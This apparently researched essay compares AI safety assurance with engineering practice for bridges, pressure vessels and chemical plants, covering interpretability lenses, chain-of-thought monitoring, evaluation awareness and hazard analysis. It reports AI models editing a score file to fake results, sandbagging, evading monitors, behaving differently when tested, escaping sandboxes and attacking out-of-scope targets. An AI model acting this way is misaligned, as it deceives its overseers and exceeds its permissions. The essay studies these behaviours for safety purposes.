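Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is computing from the numbers inside it. If it fully succeeded, it would give AI engineers much of the predictive knowledge that bridge engineers have. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a method called the Jacobian lens and applied it to Anthropic's Claude models.

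A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. After the last layer, a fixed matrix, W, converts the activation into a score for every token the model could produce next. The activations in the middle layers have no obvious meaning. To translate them, Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes at a given layer affect the final layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to obtain one matrix, J, for each layer. The lens applies it to an activation h:

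lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through processing, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered 6. The lens had therefore shown a step that Claude used to reach its answer.

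The method has also revealed misbehaviour. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model wrote the false values. In another model, which researchers had trained to sabotage code, "secretly" and "fraud" appeared at the start of its responses to ordinary requests, even when the code it wrote looked unremarkable.

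Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that this kind of monitoring is sufficient for safety. The patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When researchers removed them, Claude's performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, but it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A harmful habit that training had reinforced strongly enough might also work without these patterns. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them, and some lists make no sense to the researchers.

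The word "fraud" in the lens's output gives an overseer good reason to investigate, but the absence of such words is much weaker evidence of safety. An inspector who finds no cracks in a weld knows roughly how large a crack the instrument could have missed, but nobody has a comparable figure for the lens.

### Reading the chain of thought

Overseers can read a model's chain of thought without special tools, and METR's investigators drew many of their conclusions about the Hugging Face incident from it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, called such monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs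 alone.

The method works best when a model has to write down its difficult reasoning. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each token passes through a fixed number of layers. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a model that needs to deliberate longer has to write out intermediate results and read them back. The method also assumes that training has not taught the model to make this text look innocent. Pachocki says that OpenAI rewards the results of reasoning and tries not to judge the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

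Both conditions have become harder to maintain. Pachocki says models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of the tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold.

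OpenAI measured the effect by having GPT-5.6 Sol monitor Astra and answer questions about what Astra had done. When the monitor could see only the chain of thought, it generally did worse on Astra than on earlier runs of Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and sometimes almost none. The gap often closed when Astra wrote more. It remained on some health questions because researchers had influenced Astra's answers by changing the prompt, but Astra's chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of the change.

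Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but in one test where both models leaked the same confidential figures, Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI expects that monitors could recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing a chain of thought. It is much harder to tell from actions alone whether a model that does poor safety research lacks the ability or is holding back.

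OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can conceal its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so evasion may be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. That limit gives less protection as models become able to do harder tasks without written reasoning.

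Developers can also weaken the method by changing a model's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal activity through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. OpenAI is confident that this architecture did not cause Astra's increased control over its chain of thought. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Because developers choose their models' architecture, such a standard could help keep reasoning readable enough to monitor.

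### Copying and inspecting a network

AI systems are in some ways easier to study than reactors or animals. Developers can read every number in a network, copy the network exactly, and run it again with one thing changed. Heat and radiation limit what instruments can measure inside a reactor core. A biologist can record only a small fraction of the neurons in most animals' brains, and cannot return an animal to its exact state before an experiment. Carlsmith notes that artificial systems are much easier to edit and duplicate than brains.

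Gurnee and colleagues used this access to find out why a training method had made Claude Haiku 4.5 more honest. They had trained the model to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work and asked for them. They tested it, without asking for reflections, on 27 records in which an agent had invented a software bug. On a scale from 0 for an explicit admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the training lowered the model's average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed 176 internal patterns linked to words about ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same removal left the original model's score at 0.25, so most of the improvement depended on these patterns.

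A second test used roles with hidden instructions to deceive. Training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the chosen patterns raised it only to 0.23. Part of the improvement therefore depended on something the researchers had not identified, even though they had access to every number in the model.

Researchers can therefore read every number in a network without knowing which ones matter. Experiments like these are good at finding the cause of behaviour researchers have already seen, but a safety argument also has to cover behaviour nobody has seen. Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict whether an arbitrary task will use the patterns their lens reads. Bridge engineers eventually learned to calculate the wind speed at which a new deck would begin to flutter. AI researchers could similarly try to forecast from a network's internal activity when it will misbehave, then run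 a copy to check. If the copy is securely contained, they can repeat that check cheaply and without harming anyone. This is a good reason to think they can make present systems less opaque.

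## Systems that can tell when they are being tested

Before a new bridge opens, engineers sometimes park loaded trucks on it and measure how far the deck bends. Carmakers drive new models into barriers at a fixed speed. Both tests assume that the object behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Measuring a girder doesn't stiffen it, so its response to the test trucks predicts its response to ordinary trucks of the same weight.

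An AI model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, may behave differently when tested than in use. This matters more for AI than it would for bridges, because AI developers cannot predict a system's behaviour from its parts and so depend heavily on tests.

### Two tests that failed

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests. It used signals such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on a laboratory's rollers. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars had the software, and they had passed their laboratory tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving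 them on roads.

People designed that deception, but a selection process can produce something similar without anyone intending it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an experiment by Charles Ofria on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To stop the organisms from evolving to replicate faster, Ofria paused the system after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

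Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

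Ofria's rule deleted organisms that replicated quickly under test conditions, so the survivors included some that were slow only under those conditions, even though none of them understood the test. AI developers face a similar risk when they repeatedly train away the bad behaviour that their tests detect. The training may make a system behave well in general, or only when it recognises a test.

### Carlsmith on adversarial dynamics

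Carlsmith cites Ofria's organisms as a rudimentary case of a problem that could become much worse with advanced AI. A system has a reason to deceive its developers if it has an objective they would reject and could pursue that objective better after passing their tests. If it is also better at deceiving them than they are at detecting deception, its good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

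He writes that planes, rockets and nuclear plants can be dangerous and complicated, but they never try to appear safer than they are. He thinks the closest parallel is computer security, where defenders have to anticipate an opponent's strategy. Volkswagen's cars are only a partial exception, because the company, not the cars, was trying to mislead the regulator. Regulators can deter a company with fines and prosecutions, but nobody knows whether penalties would deter an AI system.

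Carlsmith leaves open whether sophisticated AI systems will behave this way. Many different objectives would give a system a reason to do well in training, so a deceptive system seems plausible. But he also thinks that once systems understand what their developers want, the ones that perform best may be the ones that want the same thing.

### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a passed test provides. Suppose 10% of systems are unsafe, and a test catches 90% of the unsafe ones and never fails a safe one. Out of 1,000 systems, all 900 safe ones pass, along with 10 of the 100 unsafe ones. A system that passes therefore has a 10 in 910 chance of being unsafe, or about 1%.

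Now suppose unsafe systems recognise the test 80% of the time and then behave well. Of the 100 unsafe systems, 80 pass for that reason. The test catches 18 of the other 20 and misses 2. The chance that a passing system is unsafe is now 82 in 982, or about 8%, which is only slightly lower than the original 10%.

In general, let p be the share of systems that are unsafe, c the share of unsafe systems that the test catches when they don't adapt to it, and a the share of unsafe systems that behave well because they recognise it. Then:

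P(unsafe | pass) = p[1 − c(1 − a)] / (p[1 − c(1 − a)] + 1 − p)

Repeating an honest test is very effective if the results are independent, since a system that passes twice then has about a 0.1% risk of being unsafe. But if the same 80 unsafe systems recognise the test every time, the risk cannot fall below 80 in 980, or about 8%.

In the formula, a is the share of unsafe systems that recognise the test and change their behaviour in response. If 80% of unsafe systems recognise the test but only a quarter of those act on it, a is 0.2 and a pass leaves a risk of about 3%. Safe systems that recognise the test don't affect the calculation. Developers therefore need to know how often recognition changes behaviour, as well as how often it occurs, to interpret a test result.

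### Recognising a test and saying so

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. On this scale, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. Both were better at spotting tests when the transcripts showed an agent carrying out a task.

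A model that can identify tests when asked might not think about them otherwise. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, therefore looked for signs of recognition inside six models with publicly available weights. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues (2025). In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the two activations:

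v = average of [a(real user) − a(evaluator)]

They then measured how far the activation for a new prompt pointed along v. At the best layer, this score separated ordinary conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models. A random direction did not separate them in the same way. But benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversations in style and subject, and the score may partly reflect those differences.

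The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 3,000 responses from each model, and at least 93.9% contained no sign of test awareness. The internal score also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). But the models mentioned tests more when the researchers pushed activations towards the evaluator side of v, so the internal pattern can influence what a model writes. A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

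Newer commercial models mention being tested much more often. OpenAI reports that in Apollo Research's tests at the second-highest level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest level, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Heidari and colleagues describe an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model expressed this awareness so often.

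Anthropic's models show a similar trend. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of tests more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. It had said that the earlier Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always verbalise it.

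### Behaving differently because of a test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training designed to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' chains of thought often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes it is not being tested.

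OpenAI now distinguishes metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, from oversight gaming, which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with very difficult hacking tasks and a planted weakness in a system the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted weakness in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra metagamed a great deal, but mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible. This is evidence against the explanation that Astra held back only because it recognized the weakness as a trap. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI relies on another model to interpret the chain of thought, and Astra does some of its reasoning without writing it down.

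Anthropic tries to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by examining the model's internal activity. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts of simulated tasks, and another model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

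cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, either in direction or in size. This is a serious gap. A choice shaped by awareness could be a refusal that would not have occurred in real use, or a careless shortcut that the model took because it thought nothing was at stake. The first would make the model look safer than it is, and the second would make it look more dangerous.

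Sandbox tests also help show whether awareness explains the models' better behaviour. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. Mythos 5.1 escaped about six times as often as Opus 5.5, although the two had almost the same awareness rate in the audits. Awareness is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for that difference, unless Opus 5.5 was much better at recognising the sandbox scenarios in particular.

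Models can also mistake reality for a test. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task's scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, these results are much weaker evidence about how it would act on real systems. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permissions. Load tests offer no method for detecting this error because a bridge cannot make it.

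### Ways to restore the assumption

One response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra produce a new ending while another model simulated the software tools. A judge that saw the simulated and original versions side by side chose the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra still showed signs of thinking it was being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate in the original records, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

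Astra received 34 serious misconduct flags in this simulation, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed signs of knowing it was being tested, the reduction was 57%. Expressed awareness therefore does not explain Astra's advantage, although awareness that the models did not express could still contribute to it. The comparison also rests on a small number of flags.

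Better simulation may not be enough to make tests fully realistic. Carlsmith points out that deployment gives a system more influence over the world than testing does, and that a sophisticated system might recognise this difference. Developers cannot safely give a system real control of something important just to test whether it would abuse that control.

They can instead collect evidence from real use, as the West Virginia researchers did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. Such records show what a model did to real systems, whether or not it believed it was being tested. But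 they include only behaviour that monitors notice, and they cannot rule out behaviour that a system would reserve for a rare opportunity.

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internals to suppress its awareness of being tested, then repeat the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without suppression. Ordinary tests had therefore overstated its resistance to misuse, but most of its good behaviour did not depend on recognising that it was being tested.

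This method suggests that developers could aim for consistent behaviour, which is more achievable than keeping a capable model ignorant of every test. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model that did so would satisfy the assumption behind a load test even if it recognised every test. Developers could check by raising and lowering test awareness on the same tasks and comparing the results. If they also showed that the suppression worked, a small difference would be evidence that *a* in the formula is low. Showing that the suppression worked is difficult with present interpretability tools, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

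## Generality and the limits of hazard lists

Even a model that behaves the same way in tests and in real use can do harm in a situation that nobody thought to test. Engineers usually narrow this problem by fixing what a system is for and the range of conditions in which it must work (its operating envelope). They then list the ways it could fail within that envelope and assess each one. The method assumes that the list can be close to complete. Generality undermines this assumption, because nobody can list all of a general system's uses and possible actions in advance.

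### How a pressure vessel can fail

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard way to make a hazard list. Engineers write down how each part of a system could fail, what would happen next, and what would prevent or detect the failure. Many then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

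Consider a tank of compressed air in a workshop. Its function is to store air, and its operating envelope includes a maximum pressure and a range of temperatures. A short analysis might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Corrosion thins the wall | The tank bursts below its rated pressure | Measure the wall with ultrasound |
| Weld | A crack grows | The tank leaks or bursts | Inspect the welds |
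| Relief valve | The valve sticks shut | The pressure can exceed the limit | Test the valve |
| Drain | The drain blocks | Water collects and speeds up corrosion | Check the drain regularly |
| Gauge | The gauge reads too low | An operator overfills the tank | Calibrate the gauge |

A table of failure modes for a tank with 12 parts and four failure modes per part has only 48 rows, though a real analysis would be longer. The effects are also limited, because a tank can do harm only through what it holds. The *Pressure Vessel Guidelines* from OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, list two consequences of a complete rupture: a blast and flying fragments.

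A short list of hazards doesn't make vessels safe by itself. Yukawa's *Guidelines for Pressure Vessel Safety Assessment* describes several applications in which inspectors found cracking in 30% to 50% of cases. In 1984 a vessel burst at a Union Oil plant and 17 people died. According to ABS Group's *Fracture Toughness and Brittle Failure in Critical Pressure Equipment*, a weld repair left the metal stressed and brittle, nobody gave it the heat treatment it then needed, and hydrogen helped to crack it. An analysis that examines parts one at a time can miss such a combination. But 48 failure modes form only 1,128 pairs, so engineers could check every pair.

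### The same list for an AI agent

The first entries in a hazard list are easy to write for an agent that answers a company's email, runs code and browses the web. The email server may reject a message, a program may crash, or a website may return wrong data without an error.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) transfers well to tool failures, which researchers already study systematically. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks, covering five families of failure, in which a tool fails in a predetermined way. They then checked whether the agent claimed success without evidence. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares tool failures that produce an explicit error with silent ones, which earlier studies had found harder for agents to catch.

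An agent can cause harm even when all its tools work, which makes hazards harder to list. An email tool can send a confidential file to the wrong person, or a code tool can delete a database, because the agent told it to. The analyst therefore needs rows for the agent's decisions. *FAMA* (2026) identified two main failure modes of open-source models on airline and retail tasks: misinterpreting the context and breaking the rules of the domain. These categories can help developers improve an agent, but misinterpreting the context could result in a wrong seat or a leaked password. In practice, the analyst cannot list every effect, because the effects depend on which tools the agent uses, in what order and with what content.

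Suppose an agent has 20 tools and can use any of them at each step of a ten-step task. There are 20^10, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of tools. A reviewer who judged one sequence a minute without stopping would need more than 19 million years. With three tools there are only 3^10, or 59,049, sequences, but the number of cases to review also depends on what the agent enters into each tool. If each of the three tools had just 100 importantly different inputs, there would be 300^10, or about 6 × 10^24, sequences, and a tool that runs code accepts far more than 100 different programs.

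The pressure in a tank can take infinitely many values, but engineers don't have to test them all, because a tank that withstands the highest pressure will generally withstand the lower ones. An agent's sequences of actions have no such order. Reading a customer's file may be harmless, and so may posting on a public website, but an agent that does one after the other may cause a data breach. So analysts can't check a few extreme sequences and conclude that the rest are safe.

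Likelihoods are also hard to estimate. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA suits hardware parts that fail at random, at rates engineers have measured. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from design flaws and continue until someone changes the design. With machine learning, even careful design can't guarantee the right behaviour, because developers don't design what a model learns.

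One way around this is to analyse how people build the model. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites work that applies FMEA to machine-learning development pipelines. Engineers can list the steps, such as collecting data, training and testing, but a team can do every step correctly and still produce a model with unwanted behaviour.

### Operational design domains

Automated driving is an intermediate case. A self-driving car uses software trained on data, and nobody can list every scene it will meet. Developers therefore specify an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend the system to work. As Khlaaf points out, a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

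Suppose engineers divide driving conditions into five types of road, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five densities of traffic. This gives 300 combinations. If they allow the car to drive itself only on highways, in clear weather and by day, five combinations remain. Each still contains countless scenes, but the engineers now know what data to collect and where to test. The car can also only steer, accelerate and brake, so most of the harm it can do comes from collisions.

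An operational design domain (ODD) is limited by the dimensions chosen to define it. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that the ODD shapes a system's data, testing and use, yet depends on human understanding of how conditions vary. A learned system may be sensitive to something its designers left out, such as an unusual reflection. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes defining the domain of a learned aircraft component by explicit parameters and categories of data instead of by scenarios. This makes the boundary more precise, but people still have to choose the parameters.

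Khlaaf wants to extend ODDs to AI in general. Her version covers the application, the people involved, how harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. A company that used a general model in several fields would need a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

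A car can use a map to check that it is on a highway, but it is harder to tell when a language model has left its domain. If a company allows a model to explain medicines but not to diagnose illness, someone has to judge which one a conversation involves. Often another model will make this judgment, and it can also make mistakes.

### Risk thresholds for critical uses

An operational design domain (ODD) specifies where a system may operate, but not how safe it has to be there. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) should meet established risk thresholds when they are part of safety-critical or defence systems. A risk threshold is the level above which people must act to reduce a risk.

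Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. He recommended limiting deaths from nuclear power to about one a year per 10,000 people, a risk similar to those people accept in everyday life. In their account, Starr held that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now do both.

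Engineers often express thresholds as safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail when needed. Level 1 allows a failure probability of between 1% and 10%, and level 4 allows between 0.001% and 0.01%. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 30 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

Developers could run 30,000 trials of a model that closes a valve when a tank overheats, because they can define what counts as a demand and sample the tank's operating conditions. A general assistant has no fixed set of demands to sample. This supports Khlaaf and West's view that assessing "general" safety is intractable.

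Khlaaf and West also dismiss some of the AI companies' safety claims as vague and speculative, including the claim that a model will not autonomously undermine safety measures. The Hugging Face incident weakens the charge of speculation, since hundreds of agents got around OpenAI's barriers. Anyone who uses similar agents in a critical system should now include this hazard in the analysis. But their demand for numbers still applies. A developer would have to state how often such behaviour is acceptable and how an outsider could verify the rate.

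If no available method can show that a model meets the threshold for a critical use, the consistent conclusion is that the model should not be used for that purpose.

### Probabilistic risk assessment without a complete list

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and estimate how likely each is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) modify the method for general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, that engineers can't break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system may find failure modes missing from the analysis.

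Guided sampling replaces the complete list of hazards. Assessors use a taxonomy with four main categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what its access and surroundings let it do, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. The hazards in the taxonomy are only examples, and assessors have to add their own. They imagine each aspect of the system at its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed, and ask what new harms become possible.

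Assessors have to consider harm from competence as well as incompetence. An email agent might send a message to the wrong address, or it might write a persuasive fraudulent message. A conventional failure analysis would probably include the wrong address but could miss the fraud, because the agent's writing ability would be working correctly.

The assessors then trace a path from each hazard to its consequences. A simple path has three steps:

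P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that". Because measured failure rates are scarce, assessors place their estimates in broad bands. The highest band runs from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers probabilities below one in a trillion. Severity has six levels, and a table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

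The uncertainty grows quickly along a path. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability of the whole path lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. That may be enough to decide which hazard to address first, but not to show that a system meets a threshold within that range.

The final report gives the highest risk level among the scenarios the assessors examined, so that mild scenarios don't dilute a severe one. This is cautious, but adding a scenario can raise the maximum but never lower it. A low result may therefore mean that the system is safe or that the assessors missed the worst scenario. The method can give a good reason to delay a release, but a low result is much weaker grounds for approving one.

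Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee safety and that different assessors may reach different estimates. They also warn that the prepared categories and examples may discourage assessors from imagining unusual risks. At publication, the tool was an early spreadsheet in its first user tests.

### Fixing the task and the permissions

One reply is that a product built on a general model can still be narrow. If a company gives the model one task and a few permissions, engineers can analyse the product much as they would any other machine.

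This works well when ordinary software enforces the limits. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds of up to $50, and the payment system accepts no more than 200 refunds a day. The shop can lose at most $10,000 a day in refunds, whatever customers tell the agent and however it reasons. Engineers don't have to examine any sequence of actions, because the limit holds for all of them. It also holds whether or not the agent can recognise a test. In this respect a digital system can be easier to bound than a car, because a shop can decide not to give its agent a payment tool, while a carmaker can't control the weather.

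Such a limit guards only against harm from the actions it restricts. The refund agent could still give a customer dangerous advice about a product, or persuade an employee with wider permissions to act on its behalf. Permission to run code restores much of the model's generality, because a program can do anything the surrounding computer allows.

The limits also have to withstand an agent that looks for gaps, as some of OpenAI's agents did in the July incident. Written instructions are weaker limits because they depend on the model to follow them. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, clearer instructions prevented most but not all of Astra's out-of-scope attacks.

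Tighter limits make an agent less useful. Cutting its tools from 20 to five reduces the number of ten-step sequences about a millionfold, to just under 10 million, but it also rules out every task that needs one of the other 15. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect more autonomous assistants to have more potential to cause accidents by misinterpreting instructions. Yet much of an assistant's value comes from its autonomy. One that rebooks a trip after a cancelled flight may need access to email, a calendar and a bank card while its user is asleep. Assessing each use separately also adds work, since a company with 100 uses for a model would need 100 assessments.

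A compromise is to let the agent work freely on reversible tasks and require a person's approval for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo. This keeps the agent more useful, but it takes up people's time and protects them only if they understand what they are approving.

Many current uses of AI are narrow enough for these limits to be practical. Advanced AI loses more of its usefulness under them, because its value lies largely in planning and acting across many domains. A company can show that its refund agent will never lose more than $10,000 a day, but this gives no assurance about the same model in a job with broader permissions.

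## Self-modification and the certified design

A payment system that caps an agent's refunds protects a shop only while the cap stays in place and nobody gives the agent another way to spend money. Safety certificates similarly depend on the system continuing to match what was assessed. When an aviation regulator certifies a type of airliner, it approves a particular design, and the maker has to show that each aircraft it builds conforms to that design. The certificate is evidence about future flights because the aircraft will still match the design the regulator assessed.

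People repair and improve machines after certification. The evidence that a machine is safe still applies after someone replaces a worn valve with an identical one, but it may not if the new valve is different. Industries with serious hazards therefore require someone to assess a change before it takes effect.

### Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in England, made an ingredient of nylon. Hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, flowed under pressure through six reactors in a row. In March 1974, staff found a crack in the fifth reactor. They decided to remove the reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe so that production could continue.

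The reactor openings were 28 inches across, but the widest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. The sixth reactor also stood lower than the fourth, so the pipe needed two bends. Fitters attached it to a flexible bellows at each end and rested it on scaffolding. Their only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. The post of works engineer was vacant, and nobody calculated the forces on the bent pipe. The pressure pushed on its two ends at different heights, which tended to twist it and strain the bellows sideways. Staff tested the pipe for leaks, but at a pressure too low to open the plant's safety valves.

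On 1 June the pipe gave way, and a cloud of cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. The plant had run with the pipe for about two months, which was weak evidence that it was safe. By the 3/n rule, 60 days without a failure gives 95% confidence only that failures happen less than once every 20 days on average.

The official inquiry blamed the pipe, although some engineers have disputed its account of how the failure began. The inquiry concluded that modifications should meet the same standards of design, construction and testing as the original plant. In the United States, OSHA's 1992 rule for hazardous chemical processes requires plants to have a written procedure for any change except a like-for-like replacement. Before making a change, staff must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it.

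This procedure works because a change to a plant is a distinct event that someone can postpone. Engineers can also usually tell which other parts a change will affect, so they don't have to reassess the whole plant every time.

### Medical software that keeps changing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers the nearest regulatory precedent for a product that keeps changing. The maker of a medical device normally needs the agency's permission for any change that could significantly affect safety. This requirement is awkward for machine-learning software, which developers may want to retrain often. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device.

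The agency's December 2024 guidance describes a plan in which the maker lists the intended changes, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new application.

The plan for a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might let the maker retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided that it still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a set of test scans. If a retrained version finds only 93%, the maker has to keep the old one. The maker could not use the plan to turn the program into a tumour detector, because that would be a new use.

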